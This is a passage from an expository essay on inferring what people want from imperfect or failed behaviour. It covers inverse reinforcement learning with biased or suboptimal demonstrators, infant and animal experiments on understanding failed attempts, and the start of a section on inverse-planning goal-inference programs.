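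For example, a person might cross a grid of ice with holes in it, where moves sometimes slip sideways and two squares carry rewards. The larger reward is worth 4 and the smaller is worth either 1 or nothing. A rational person takes a detour round a hole to the larger reward in both cases, so a learner can't find out what the smaller one is worth. A short-sighted person who plans only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is worth 1, so a learner can tell from their route that it is worth something.

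Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulator, where a car had to merge into traffic. The learner began with four equally likely reward functions, so the true one had a probability of 25%. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the reward, and the learner's probability for the true reward stayed at about 25% (a geometric mean I calculated from their scores).

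It rose to about 50% with a driver who planned only three steps ahead, because that driver swerved off the road to overtake whenever speed mattered enough.

They also prove that such cases exist in general. Suppose one of two options is better than the other by either 1 or 2. A perfectly rational person always picks the better option, so the learner can't tell how much better it is. A noisily rational person with $\beta$ at 1 picks it 73% of the time if the difference is 1 and 88% of the time if it is 2, so a learner who knows $\beta$ can infer the difference from the frequency. If the learner doesn't know $\beta$, a frequency of 88% also fits a difference of 1 and a $\beta$ of 2, which is a mild form of the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

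A learner with the wrong idea of someone's mistakes can draw worse conclusions than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial probabilities. This sometimes happened when Chan and colleagues had a learner assume noisy rationality for people who had other biases. In the ice grid, for instance, it saw a short-sighted person walk to the nearer reward and inferred that the farther one was not much better. The learner often did better than it did by assuming noisy rationality if it knew the kind of bias but not its strength, or if it mistook one form of short-sightedness for another.

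An approximate account of people's mistakes may therefore be enough, but it has to come from a source other than the behaviour itself. Chan and colleagues concede that their work is an analysis and not a practical method. They add that Rohin Shah and colleagues' earlier attempt to learn people's biases from data brought very little benefit, which Shah's team attributed to their neural network being less reliable than exact planning.

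### Stating how far each person may fall short

A learner may not need to know how people go wrong if someone can say how badly. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, give each demonstrator $k$ a limit $\epsilon_k$ on how far that person may fall short of the best behaviour. The learner keeps every reward function that respects all the limits:

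$$\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D}) = \Big\{\, r : \max_{d}\, r \cdot d \;-\; r \cdot d_k \le \epsilon_k \ \text{ for every demonstrator } k \Big\}$$

Here $d_k$ lists the share of time that demonstrator $k$ spends on each action in each situation, with later moments counting for less. Multiplying each share by its reward and adding these up gives $r \cdot d_k$, what the demonstrator earns. The first term is the most that any behaviour $d$ could earn. The rewards can't be negative and must add up to 1, so that every shortfall lies between 0 and 1.

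In a village where the clinic is open, people choose between the clinic, worth $c$, and the remedy, worth $1 - c$. Only the clinic actually has value, so the true $c$ is 1. A neighbour who goes to the clinic 80% of the time therefore falls 0.2 short of the best he could do on average, and the learner is told that 0.2 is the most he falls short by. If $c$ were 0.3, the remedy would be worth 0.7 and the neighbour would earn $0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.38$. He would then fall short by 0.32, which is over his limit, so the learner rules out that value of $c$. Repeating this for every value from 0 to 1 leaves those from 0.375 to 1. A second neighbour, who goes 95% of the time and has a limit of 0.05, narrows the range to between about 0.474 and 1.

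Adding people can only shrink the set, and the true reward stays in it as long as no limit is too low. If the first neighbour were wrongly described as perfect, with a limit of 0, only the value 0.5 would be left, and the learner would have discarded the truth. Kim and colleagues therefore assume that every limit is large enough to keep the true reward. The value 0.5 makes the two options equally good, so nobody can fall short under it and no limit can rule it out. To avoid picking a useless reward like this, Kim and colleagues choose the one that gives the demonstrators the biggest lead over a baseline behaviour known to be worse, such as acting at random.

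### Two guarantees

Kim and colleagues prove two results about the rewards that remain. Both concern the gap, which is the most that the truly best behaviour $d^*$ could fall short under any of these rewards. If the gap is zero, the best behaviour is optimal under all of them. One result is the bound

$$\text{gap} \le \min_{(d,\,\epsilon)} \big( \lVert d - d^* \rVert_1 + \epsilon \big)$$

The term $\lVert d - d^* \rVert_1$ adds up the differences between a demonstrator's shares of time and those of the best behaviour, and $\epsilon$ is the stated limit. The bound uses the demonstrator, or mixture of demonstrators, for which the sum of these two terms is smallest. For the neighbour who goes to the clinic 80% of the time, the differences are 0.2 for the clinic and 0.2 for the remedy, and the limit is 0.2, so the bound is $0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6$. This is loose, since the real gap is 0.25. For the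 neighbour who goes 95% of the time, the bound is 0.15 and the real gap is about 0.05. One nearly perfect demonstrator with a correspondingly small stated limit is enough to make the gap small, however many poor demonstrators there are.

The other result does not need a nearly perfect demonstrator. A reward is wrong here if the best behaviour falls short by more than some amount $\delta$ under it. For every wrong reward, the record must contain a demonstrator who meets two conditions. First, under some reward that makes the best behaviour optimal, the demonstrator falls short by an amount within $\delta$ of the stated limit $\epsilon$. Second, the best behaviour's lead over the demonstrator is larger under the wrong reward than under that one. Under the wrong reward, the best behaviour then falls short by more than $\delta$ and the demonstrator trails it by more than $\epsilon - \delta$,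 so the demonstrator falls short by more than $\epsilon$. This breaks the limit, so the learner discards the wrong reward. If this happens for every wrong reward, the gap is at most $\delta$. Several people who each know a different part of a task could then replace an expert.

The condition is harder to meet than it sounds. If a reward is given only for actions that the best behaviour never includes, the best behaviour scores zero under it and can't score higher than any demonstrator. No record can meet the condition for such a reward, so the theorem's $\delta$ can't be smaller than the best behaviour's shortfall under it. In the village, a reward given only for the remedy makes that shortfall 1, the largest possible, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The theorem can be useful in long tasks with many small parts, where no single wrong action could take up much of anyone's time.

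### Why other methods can fail

Kim and colleagues also construct cases in which their bound is arbitrarily small, but noisy rationality and ranking still give a badly wrong reward. In the case against noisy rationality, poor demonstrators outnumber good ones. Suppose one villager goes to the clinic 90% of the time and two never go, so the clinic's share across all three is 30%. With $\beta$ at 1 for everyone, noisy rationality explains this best if the remedy is worth 0.85 more than the clinic. In the new method, the two who never go get a limit of 1, which rules out nothing, while the first villager's limit of 0.1 keeps $c$ between 0.44 and 1.

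The proof assumes that the learner fixes each person's $\beta$ before inferring the reward, so it doesn't directly cover methods that estimate reliability from the data, such as Beliaev and Pedarsani's.

The example used against ranking has three options, A, B and C, of which A is the best. One demonstrator always picks A, two pick B almost every time, and one always picks C. The learner is given three comparisons, which rank each of the first three demonstrators above the one who picks C. Two of these comparisons favour B, so the formula that T-REX uses to turn rankings into rewards gives all the reward to B. These comparisons leave out that the demonstrator who picks A is better than the two who pick B. If those two comparisons are added, with the B demonstrators picking B 95% of the time and A otherwise, the same formula gives all the reward to A. The new method, by contrast, is given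 a limit of 0 for the demonstrator who picks A, which amounts to identifying that demonstrator as perfect. The example shows that an incomplete ranking can mislead a learner, but it is not evidence against complete rankings.

### Experiments with partial knowledge

Kim and colleagues tested their method in a grid of 20 by 20 squares with 20 portals, each of which carries a program from one square to another. The goal was one corner of the grid. Demonstrators used the portals they knew about and walked as if the others did not exist. In one version, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to the twentieth, who knew them all. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal, and each knew a different one. Every demonstrator had a stated limit of 0.1. The table shows how far the best behaviour fell short under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random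 maps. Lower values are better.

| Demonstrators | New method, 1 demonstrator | New method, 20 demonstrators | Noisy rationality, 1 demonstrator | Noisy rationality, 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different portal | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second row is more interesting because none of those demonstrators was close to the best behaviour. The new method combined information from their demonstrations, while noisy rationality hardly improved. Kim and colleagues say their second theorem predicts this. That seems to overstate what the theorem shows, since its guarantee would be weak in this grid, where a program could spend more than half of its discounted time standing on one square, which the best behaviour never does. The table also reports the single reward that the method chose,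 whereas the theorem concerns the worst reward left in the set.

A similar test used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to solve arithmetic questions by writing a chain of one to five calls to tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and raising to a power. Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote a dummy call wherever another was needed. The trained model scored a correct answer and an answer with one wrong tool. With the new method, the correct answer got the higher score 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five. Noisy rationality averaged 32.3%, which is worse than guessing, because most of the calls it learned from were dummies.

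Part of the new method's advantage may come from extra information. The method rewards demonstrators for being unlike a baseline, and the baseline was an answer made up entirely of dummy calls, so the researchers had in effect marked dummy calls as bad. Even so, both experiments show that people who each know only part of a task can teach all of it if together they cover every part.

### Who could state the shortfall

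All of this depends on the stated limits, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge may not be available in practice. They suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while checking the learner's performance. An engineer can do that for a robot, but nobody can check how well a learner has understood the woman without knowing what she wants.

If the learner knows that the clinic is shut, her limit should be 0, because she does the best she can. But no possible behaviour then includes treatment, so the value of treatment affects nobody's total, and her record fits any value. If the learner thinks that the clinic is open, her true shortfall is 1, since she never gets the only thing worth anything. A limit of 0.1 would allow only values of $c$ up to 0.55. Adding the neighbour who goes to the clinic 80% of the time would narrow the range to between 0.375 and 0.55, which excludes the true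 value.

A health worker who had seen the locked door could state a limit of 1 without knowing what the woman wanted. That limit would stop the learner from drawing any conclusion from her record, including a false one. As with Beliaev and Pedarsani's method, the information would have to come from neighbours who could get in.

Even then, the final step could go wrong. With the woman and that neighbour as the demonstrators, the average share of visits to the clinic is 40%, compared with 50% for random choice. The method picks the reward that gives the demonstrators the biggest lead over this random baseline, which here is the lowest value in the range, 0.375. The learner would therefore recommend the remedy, even though the true value was in the range. The rule assumes that demonstrators do much better than the baseline, which may not hold when a door is locked.

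### What an attempt is worth

A learner can do better if it accounts for how likely the woman thought she was to get treatment. Suppose treatment has a utility of 10 for her if she wants it and 0 if she doesn't, and the learner initially considers both equally likely. Walking to the clinic lowers her utility by 1, and staying at home doesn't change it. She believes there is a 0.2 probability that the clinic will be open, and she is noisily rational with $\beta = 1$.

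If she wants treatment, trying is worth $0.2 \times 10 - 1 = 1$ to her. If she doesn't, it is worth −1. The formula for noisy rationality gives the probability that she tries in each case:

$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1} + e^{0}} \approx 0.73 \qquad\qquad \frac{e^{-1}}{e^{-1} + e^{0}} \approx 0.27$$

One try therefore raises the probability that she wants treatment from 0.5 to $0.73/(0.73 + 0.27) = 0.73$. Two tries raise it to 0.88, if the first failure doesn't change her estimate of the chance of success. The locked door adds no evidence, because it would have been locked whether or not she wanted treatment.

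Now suppose she knows that the clinic is shut. Trying is worth −1 to her whether or not she wants treatment, so she is equally likely to try in either case. The learner's probability that she wants treatment therefore stays at 0.5 whatever she does. A learner that wrongly assumes she could walk in would calculate that trying is worth 9 to her if she wants treatment. It would then expect her to stay at home with a probability of only 0.00012 if she wants treatment and 0.73 if she doesn't. After seeing her stay at home once, it would lower the probability that she wants treatment to about 0.0002.

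The same calculation for other chances shows how much depends on this one number.

| Chance of success that she believes in | Probability that she wants treatment, after one try | Probability that she wants treatment, after one day at home |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.0002 |

A single try never raises the probability that she wants treatment above 0.79, because someone who doesn't want it still tries 27% of the time by mistake. But a day at home can be overwhelming evidence that she doesn't want treatment if she believed the clinic was open, and is no evidence if she knew it was shut. A learner that is wrong about her belief can therefore make its worst mistakes about what she wants when she stays home.

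Her choice depends on the chance she believes she has, not the real one. If the real chance is 0.05, a perfectly rational woman who knows this stays at home whether she wants treatment or not, because trying would be worth at most $0.05 \times 10 - 1 = -0.5$. If she wrongly believes that the chance is 0.2, she goes if she wants treatment and stays at home if she doesn't. Because of her mistake, her choice reveals what she wants, just as optimism helped the learner in the experiments by Chan and colleagues.

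The learner may not know what she believes. Suppose it assigns equal probability to the clinic being always open and always shut, and assumes that she knows which. After one day at home, the probability that she wants treatment falls to 0.33 and stays there however many more days she spends at home, while the probability that the clinic is shut rises to 0.67. Even if the learner gives the clinic only a 10% chance of being shut, the probability that she wants treatment never falls below 0.09, compared with 0.0002 for the learner that assumes the clinic is open.

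More days at home can't settle the matter, but someone could check the door. If it is shut, the days at home no longer affect the probability, and the only remaining evidence is any attempt she made while she still thought she might get in. One such attempt puts the probability at 0.73, even if she then gave up. The learner that assumes the door was always open would put it at 0.0006 after the same attempt and one day at home.

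## Experiments with children and animals

A toddler watching an adult fail at a task has the same problem as the learners in the earlier sections, but without labels, rankings or stated limits. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people can judge each other's wants only because they share assumptions that observation alone can't supply. Developmental psychologists have tried to find out how early children make such assumptions, and some researchers have asked the same about animals. These experiments have an advantage over any study of the woman at the clinic, because the experimenter scripts the failure and so knows what the adult was supposed to want.

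### Finishing what an adult failed to do

Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, tested forty 18-month-olds, who were too young to say what they thought an adult was trying to do. He handed them the objects the adult had used so they could show it instead. His laboratory built the five objects, so no child could have played with them before. Researchers have since given this task to language models.

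Each child sat on a parent's lap across a table from the experimenter. Ten children saw him complete each act three times in about 20 seconds. Ten saw him try each act three times and fail in a slightly different way each time, without showing in his words or face that he had failed. Ten got the objects with no demonstration. The last ten watched him handle the objects for just as long without doing or attempting the acts, for example by pushing the ends of the dumbbell inwards. Every child then had 20 seconds with each object. The table shows how many of the ten children in each group did what the adult intended.

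| Object and intended act | How the adult failed | No demonstration | Handling only | Failed attempts | Completed act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dumbbell: pull it apart | His hand slipped off one end | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Box: press a sunken button with a stick | The stick came down beside the button | 4 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Loop: hang it on a prong | The loop fell beside or below the prong | 1 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
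| Beads: lower them into a cylinder | The beads fell outside | 3 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Square with a hole: fit it over a post | The hole missed the post | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Average acts per child, out of five | | 1.2 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 |

Children who saw only failures did as well as children who saw the acts completed. They were also nearly as quick, averaging 5.1 seconds compared with 4.0, and Meltzoff found no trial and error on the videotapes. Both groups had trouble fitting the square over the post.

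The children could have copied the adult's misses. Children of this age do copy pointless movements. Nine of the ten who watched the adult merely handle the objects repeated at least one of his arbitrary movements. Meltzoff thinks it unlikely that the children were trying to copy the misses and hit the targets by accident, because missing was easier than hitting and the children succeeded quickly with all five objects. When a child's hands slipped off the dumbbell, as the adult's had, the child immediately pulled harder until it came apart.

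The pattern of misses may have revealed more about the target, since the stick came down to the left of the button, then to the right, then too high. Grollman and Billard's robot, which searched between two failures, would look in roughly the right place without any concept of what a person wants.

Meltzoff's second experiment addresses part of this worry. He showed the dumbbell to 60 more children of the same age. Half saw a woman try to pull it apart and lose her grip. The other half saw two mechanical arms grip it with pincers, move outwards and slip off in the same way. Both groups watched closely, and neither seemed frightened. After watching the woman, 60% of the children pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% after watching the machine. In the first experiment, 20% to 40% of the control children had pulled it apart, so the children who watched the machine seem to have learned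 nothing from its movements.

Meltzoff cautions that the children may have seen that the pulling had a goal without thinking that the adult had anything in mind. He also doubts that 18-month-olds consider plans that someone has formed but not begun to carry out.

### Whether the objects gave the answer away

Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, argue that the children could have produced Meltzoff's result by noticing what the objects could do together, without considering what the adult wanted. For example, it is fairly obvious what to do with a loop lying next to a prong. In Meltzoff's failed-attempt demonstrations, the beads crossed the rim of the cylinder before they fell, whereas in the handling control they never touched it.

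Huang and colleagues made copies of the five objects and ran two experiments, each with 40 children in four groups. The first, with children of about 19 months, repeated three of Meltzoff's conditions and added one in which a screen hid the adult's actions. The children looked at each object for ten seconds. The experimenter did the act behind the screen and then took the screen away, so that they saw the result for another ten seconds. With the box, they only heard the buzzer. In the second experiment, with children of about 17 months, a new condition replaced the handling control. The experimenter held the parts about a centimetre apart for ten seconds and put them back. The loop, for instance, hung in front of the prong but never went over it or fell. He did this only once per object, because repeating it might have looked like trying and failing. The dumbbell has no parts to bring together,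 so he held it still.

The table gives the average share of acts the children completed. Huang and colleagues counted the acts completed at any time within 20 seconds, as Meltzoff had, and separately counted those that were the first thing a child did.

| What the children saw | First experiment, within 20 seconds | First experiment, first action | Second experiment, within 20 seconds | Second experiment, first action |
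|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed act | 76% | 60% | 70% | 62% |
| Failed attempts | 54% | 32% | 44% | 24% |
| Before and after only | 48% | 26% | 39% | 16% |
| Parts held close together | not tested | not tested | 48% | 28% |
| Handling only | 25% | 12% | not tested | not tested |

Within 20 seconds, the children who saw failed attempts did not reliably do better than those who saw only the objects before and after the act, or only the parts held close together. Only the children who saw the completed act stood out in their first actions. Huang and colleagues ask why the others, if they had understood what the adult wanted, did not do it straight away. They suggest that these children may have learned what the objects were for by exploring them first.

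Some of this evidence is less damaging than it looks. The children who watched the screen had seen the loop hanging on the prong, while those who saw failures had to work out that it belonged there, so similar scores don't show that both groups reached them in the same way. The first action is also a doubtful test, because a child who knows that the loop belongs on the prong may still need to handle it before managing the last step, which the adult never showed. With ten children in a group, an experiment can easily miss a real difference.

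The children's performance after seeing the parts held close together is harder to explain on Meltzoff's view, because they saw neither the result nor an attempt. An adult who holds a loop in front of a prong for ten seconds may look like someone about to hang it there, but that is a weaker cue than three failed tries, and the children did just as well with it. Meltzoff's test with a machine doesn't settle the matter, because he used only the dumbbell. The dumbbell is the only object that has to be pulled apart, so the idea that bringing parts together suggests joining them applies only to the other four.

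A toddler holding a loop reaches the same result whether she infers the goal from the person or from the object. The distinction matters a great deal for the clinic, because a clinic has the same purpose no matter who is standing outside it. A learner that considered only the building would conclude that everyone near it wants treatment, including the people in Nepal who think prayers work better.

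### Other ages and other agents

Later experiments found the same effect, but only at some ages. Bellagamba and Tomasello (1999) found that 18-month-olds completed 72% of acts after watching failed attempts, while 12-month-olds seldom did. Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues (2006), in *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants*, point out that the younger children may still understand goals, because the task also requires them to imagine a result nobody has shown them and produce it.

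Johnson, Booth and O'Hearn (2001) found the effect at 15 months in a study of a non-human agent, so children don't seem to need a human demonstrator. They may have ignored Meltzoff's machine because they need some sign that a demonstrator acts for itself, and two pincers sticking out of a box give little. Research with robots fits this explanation. *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development* (Flatebø, Tran and colleagues, 2024) reviews 29 studies of children under three, including research on whether they attribute intentions to a humanoid robot whose actions fail. In these studies, children often understood robots better when the robots responded to them.

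### Unwilling or unable

Meltzoff's adults were always trying to succeed, but in ordinary life an observer must also tell a person who can't do something from one who won't. Behne and colleagues (2005) tested whether infants do this by having an adult fail to give them a toy. Sometimes she teased the infant with the toy or played with it herself, and sometimes she tried to pass it over and clumsily dropped it. The infant didn't get the toy in either case. From nine months, infants were more impatient when the adult was unwilling, reaching for the toy and looking away more often.

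Call and colleagues (2004) did something similar with 12 zoo chimpanzees that were used to getting fruit through a hole in a clear panel. In some trials the experimenter offered a piece and pulled it back. In others he seemed willing to give it but dropped it or couldn't get it through the hole. The chimpanzees begged and protested more when he teased them than when he couldn't get the fruit through the hole, but not reliably more than when he dropped it. They left sooner when he teased them than when he dropped it, but not reliably sooner than when he couldn't get it through the hole.

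This mixed pattern makes sense if the animals cared about their chances as well as the man's attitude. Waiting can be worthwhile if he is clumsy, because he may succeed next time, but it is pointless if the hole is too small, however much he wants to share. How long an animal waits is therefore a poor measure of whether it thinks the man is willing, just as a day at home was a poor measure of what the woman wanted.

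Völter, Lonardo and colleagues (2023), in *Unwilling or unable?*, found that dogs respond differently to a person who is unwilling to feed them and one who is unable to. An earlier study had reported that dogs approached the unable person sooner. But the person in that study said "ha-ha!" when teasing and "oops!" when clumsy, and the dogs could walk round the barrier, so dropped food may have drawn them. In the new study, a silent experimenter with a neutral face sat behind a clear panel and offered slices of sausage through a hole. She pulled the sausage back, dropped it so that it rolled out of the dog's reach, or pushed it against a second panel that covered the holes. Each trial lasted 30 seconds, and she fed the dog normally in between.

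Two groups of 48 pet dogs both reacted more impatiently when the person seemed unwilling than when she seemed unable. Cameras and software that tracked the dogs' movements also detected the difference, so the finding doesn't rest only on human judges. However, the dogs did not later prefer the willing experimenter. Völter and colleagues leave open how the dogs told the cases apart. The dogs may understand what the person is trying to do, or they may have learned over years of living with people that they often get to eat food someone drops.

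Völter and colleagues also list studies in which capuchin monkeys and horses reacted differently to teasing than to clumsiness, and studies in which macaques and grey parrots reacted differently to teasing than to a blocked path. Some of the groups were tiny, with six capuchins and three parrots.

### The person or the toy

When someone tries and fails, the cause may be the person or the world. Gweon and Schulz (2011) examined how 16-month-olds decide between these causes when they themselves fail. The infants first watched two adults press a button on a toy that was supposed to play music. In one condition, each adult succeeded once and failed once, which suggests that the toy is unreliable. In the other, one adult always succeeded and the other always failed, which suggests that some people can't work it. The infants then pressed the button on a toy, and nothing happened. Those who had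 seen evidence of an unreliable toy tended to reach for a different toy, while those who had seen one adult always succeed tended to pass theirs to a parent.

Infants this young can therefore work out the cause of a failure from the pattern of failures across people, and act on it sensibly. The same reasoning would help at the clinic. If everyone who walks there comes home untreated, the clinic is probably shut, but if her neighbours come home treated and she does not, the cause is something about her or something that affects only her.

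### Taking the obstacle away

Brandone and Wellman (2009) tested whether infants understand what a person is reaching for by removing an obstacle and seeing what the infants expected next. Infants first saw a person reach over a barrier for a ball, either getting it or falling short. The experimenters then took the barrier away and measured how long the infants looked at different reaches, since infants tend to look longer at what they don't expect. An infant who understands that the person wants the ball should expect the arm to go straight to it, and should look longer if the arm still curves as if over the barrier. Infants of 10 and 12 months showed this pattern even when the earlier reach had failed, but 8-month-olds showed it only when the reach had succeeded.

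A recent experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* (2025), 24 twelve-month-old infants saw one character remove an obstacle between another character and an object. They looked longer when the second character then took an unnecessary detour than when it went straight to the object. This result was about 324 times as likely if infants expect the direct route as if they don't. The paper's main question was whether infants think of helping as making someone better off, and it did not find that they do.

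Of these experiments, the one by Schwier and colleagues, which uses a locked door, comes closest to the clinic. An adult showed 32 12-month-old infants a toy dog walking up the path to a cardboard house. For half of the infants, the door was locked, and the dog nudged it twice, backed away and jumped in through the chimney. For the other half, the door was open, but the dog made the same movements and still used the chimney. The adult then opened the door, pointed out that it was open and gave the dog to the infant.

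After seeing the dog pass up an open door, 13 of 16 infants (81%) put it through the chimney at least once, compared with 7 of 16 (44%) when the door had been locked. The infants seem to have understood that the dog preferred the chimney when the door was open and settled for it when the door was locked. A learner that likewise treated the woman's home remedy as second-best would stop recommending it once the clinic opened. But the difference appeared only on the second of two tries, and it may have a simpler explanation. The infants who had seen the door locked then saw it open for the first time, which may simply have made it more interesting.

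### The lamp and the blanket

Schwier and colleagues based their experiment on a better-known one by Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002). An adult switched on a lamp by pressing it with her forehead while 14-month-olds watched. In one group, her hands lay free on the table. In the other, she was holding a blanket around her shoulders. A week later, 69% of the infants in the first group used their own heads, but only 21% of the second group did. The usual explanation is that the first group thought she must have had some reason to use her head when her hands were free, while the second group thought she had no choice and so used their own hands, which were free.

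The formula for noisy rationality shows why this would be good reasoning. Suppose an infant thinks there is a 10% chance that using the head is better than using a hand by 1 unit, and a 90% chance that it is worse by 1 unit. With $\beta$ at 2, an adult with free hands uses her head 88% of the time if it is better and 12% of the time if it is worse. After one demonstration, the probability that the head is better rises to

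$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.88}{0.1 \times 0.88 + 0.9 \times 0.12} \approx 0.45$$

After the demonstrator uses her head three times with her hands free, the probability that using the head is better is about 98%. If her hands are busy, she uses her head whichever method is better, so the probability stays at 10% however often she does it. The learner at the clinic needed to make the same correction for constraints on the demonstrator.

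It is less clear that infants reason like this. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, noticed that the two demonstrations also looked different. The odd sight of an adult wrapped tightly in a blanket may have distracted the infants from what she did with her head. They repeated the original conditions with 14 infants each and added two new ones with 15 each. In one, the adult wrapped herself in the blanket before a five-minute warm-up and played ball with her feet, so that the infants got used to the sight. In the other, her hands were free, but she put two boxes with bright red smiley faces on the table.

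| Demonstration | Infants who used their heads | What reasoning about her options predicts | What distraction predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands free | 71% | High | High |
| Hands busy | 29% | Low | Low |
| Hands busy, infants used to the blanket | 73% | Low | High |
| Hands free, smiley faces on the table | 53% | High | Lower |

The third row matters most, because those infants had more time than any others to learn that the adult couldn't use her hands, yet they copied the head touch as often as those who saw free hands. Beisert and colleagues say this rules out reasoning about options as the cause of the original effect. That is too strong for one study with about 15 infants per group, especially since the result with the smiley faces did not differ reliably from either of the original conditions. Watching someone play without her hands for five minutes might also change what infants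 expect of her. Still, their explanation predicted the third result and the reasoning explanation predicted the opposite, so the lamp experiment is now weak evidence that infants take constraints into account.

Beisert and colleagues doubt similar claims about 12-month-olds, chimpanzees and dogs for the same reason. Their explanation that the blanket was distracting doesn't apply directly to the locked door, because the dog made the same movements in both conditions and nobody wore anything strange. But it is a reason to consider seriously whether the newly opened door was a distraction.

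### Helping and learning after a failure

When someone drops a pen and tries but fails to reach it, young children often pick it up. Ellis, Lewington and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling of Early Social Cognitive Skills in Typically Developing Infants and Children*, gave 86 children aged 14 to 34 months a set of tasks that included this situation and a short version of Meltzoff's task. In control trials, the adult threw the pen down on purpose and did not try to reach it. The children's responses in those trials indicated that they helped because they saw the adult wanted the pen, not just because it was on the floor.

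More children passed the helping task than any other. Completing an adult's failed act was harder, about as hard as using a pointing gesture to find a hidden toy. This fits the suggestion by Schwier and colleagues that Meltzoff's task is hard because the child must imagine the result. In the helping task, the pen is in plain view and the child only has to bring it closer. Treatment at a closed clinic is more like the result in Meltzoff's task, because the observer has to imagine it.

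Seeing a failed reach before a success can teach infants more than seeing the success alone. *What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn* (Fagard, Rat-Fischer and colleagues, 2016) reviews work in which 16-month-olds could not learn from an ordinary demonstration how to pull in a toy car with a small rake. Fagard's team then tested 70 infants of that age in five groups. In one group, the adult stretched her arm towards the car and said, "I can't get it," before using the rake. These infants used the rake on the car more than those in any other group, including one in which the car moved by itself to attract attention and one in which the adult stretched her arm towards an empty spot. The infants seem to have learned from the failed reach what the rake was for. The adult's words may also have helped, though it is unclear how much of the sentence a 16-month-old follows.

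Infants also seem to care whether someone was trying to help others. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2015), in *The Development of Infants' Sensitivity to Behavioral Intentions*, showed 12-month-olds cartoons of a circle trying to climb a hill. One shape pushed it up and another pushed it down. The infants later looked longer when the circle joined the shape that had pushed it down than when it joined its helper (27 seconds against 11), as if they expected it to prefer the helper. When the helper tried but slid down the hill with the circle, the difference disappeared (12 seconds against 16). At 16 months, infants did expect the circle to prefer the failed helper.

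But the 12-month-olds also managed it in a third experiment, in which the cartoon left the outcome unclear. Lee and colleagues take this to mean that infants of that age can judge a helper by its intention, but that seeing the helper fail makes this harder. They also cite an experiment by Hamlin in which eight-month-olds reached for a character who had tried and failed to help over one who had tried and failed to hinder. So the age at which infants recognize the intention behind a failed attempt depends a good deal on how the experiment tests them.

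### Slips and lasting obstacles

Most of the failures in these experiments are slips. Meltzoff's adult could have hung up the loop on his fourth try, and the child who takes it from him faces no obstacle. The goals are simple too. The loop, prong and post were each built for one act, and the ball, pen and car are in plain sight. The observer chooses among very few possible goals, as the volunteers did in the maze with three gems. Someone walking to a clinic could have many possible goals, and an observer can't tell from the road which one is right.

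The adults in these experiments also never give up. The experimenter in Meltzoff's study tries three times in 20 seconds and then hands over the object, and the experimenter with the sausage keeps offering it for the full half minute even if the dog walks away. The woman, by contrast, stops going after a few wasted trips, and the rest of her record contains only the home remedy. The experiment with the locked cardboard door comes closest to her case, since the dog in it tries the door and then does something else. But only the easier way in is blocked and the dog still gets into the house, so the infant sees the goal reached and has to judge only which route the adult would have preferred.

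The lamp experiment also resembles the woman's later days in that the adult with the blanket never tries to use her hands, just as the woman who knows that the clinic is shut never sets out. The demonstration contains no evidence that the adult would rather have used her hands, so an infant who concludes this must already assume that people normally press lamps with their hands. Similarly, an observer could not infer that the woman wants treatment without already knowing that sick people normally do. A fairer test would let infants watch someone find a door locked, settle for something worse behind another door and stop trying the first one. The experimenter would then unlock the first door and see which one the infants expected that person to choose.

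## Models that infer goals from failure, compared with people

Experimenters can't tell whether a toddler who hangs up the loop has worked out something about the adult or about the loop. Cognitive scientists can inspect how a computer program works, so they have written programs that infer someone's goal from their actions, including failed ones, and checked how closely the inferences match those of people who watch the same scenes.

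These programs use inverse planning. The older ones work out the best way to reach each possible goal and measure how far the observed actions depart from it. This takes far too long in all but the simplest settings. It also goes wrong when someone ruins their own chances of reaching a goal, because a perfect planner with that goal would never have done so. Programs in the neighbouring field of plan recognition do even worse here. According to *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the formulas in those programs assume that people can always reach their goals, so the programs can't identify a goal the person has put out of reach. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues replaced the perfect planner with a short-sighted one.

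### A planner that stops thinking early

Sequential inverse plan search (SIPS) simulates an agent that searches forward from its current situation, examining one possible future situation at a time until a randomly drawn budget runs out. The budget is set by something like a series of weighted coin tosses. Each toss adds one situation with probability 0.95, and the count ends at the second toss that fails. The agent examines 38 situations on average, and very short or very long searches are rare.

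The agent prefers to examine situations that look promising. It scores each situation $s$ by adding the cost of getting there, $c(s)$, to a rough estimate of the distance still to go, $h(s)$, and chooses the next one to examine with probability

$$P(s) \propto e^{-f(s)/\gamma}, \qquad f(s) = c(s) + h(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ sets how random the search is. If two squares in a maze have scores of 10 and 11, the agent examines the better one first 88% of the time when $\gamma$ is 0.5, and almost always when $\gamma$ is 0.1. The randomness has the same form as in the Boltzmann model of noisy rationality, but it affects what the agent thinks about rather than what it does.

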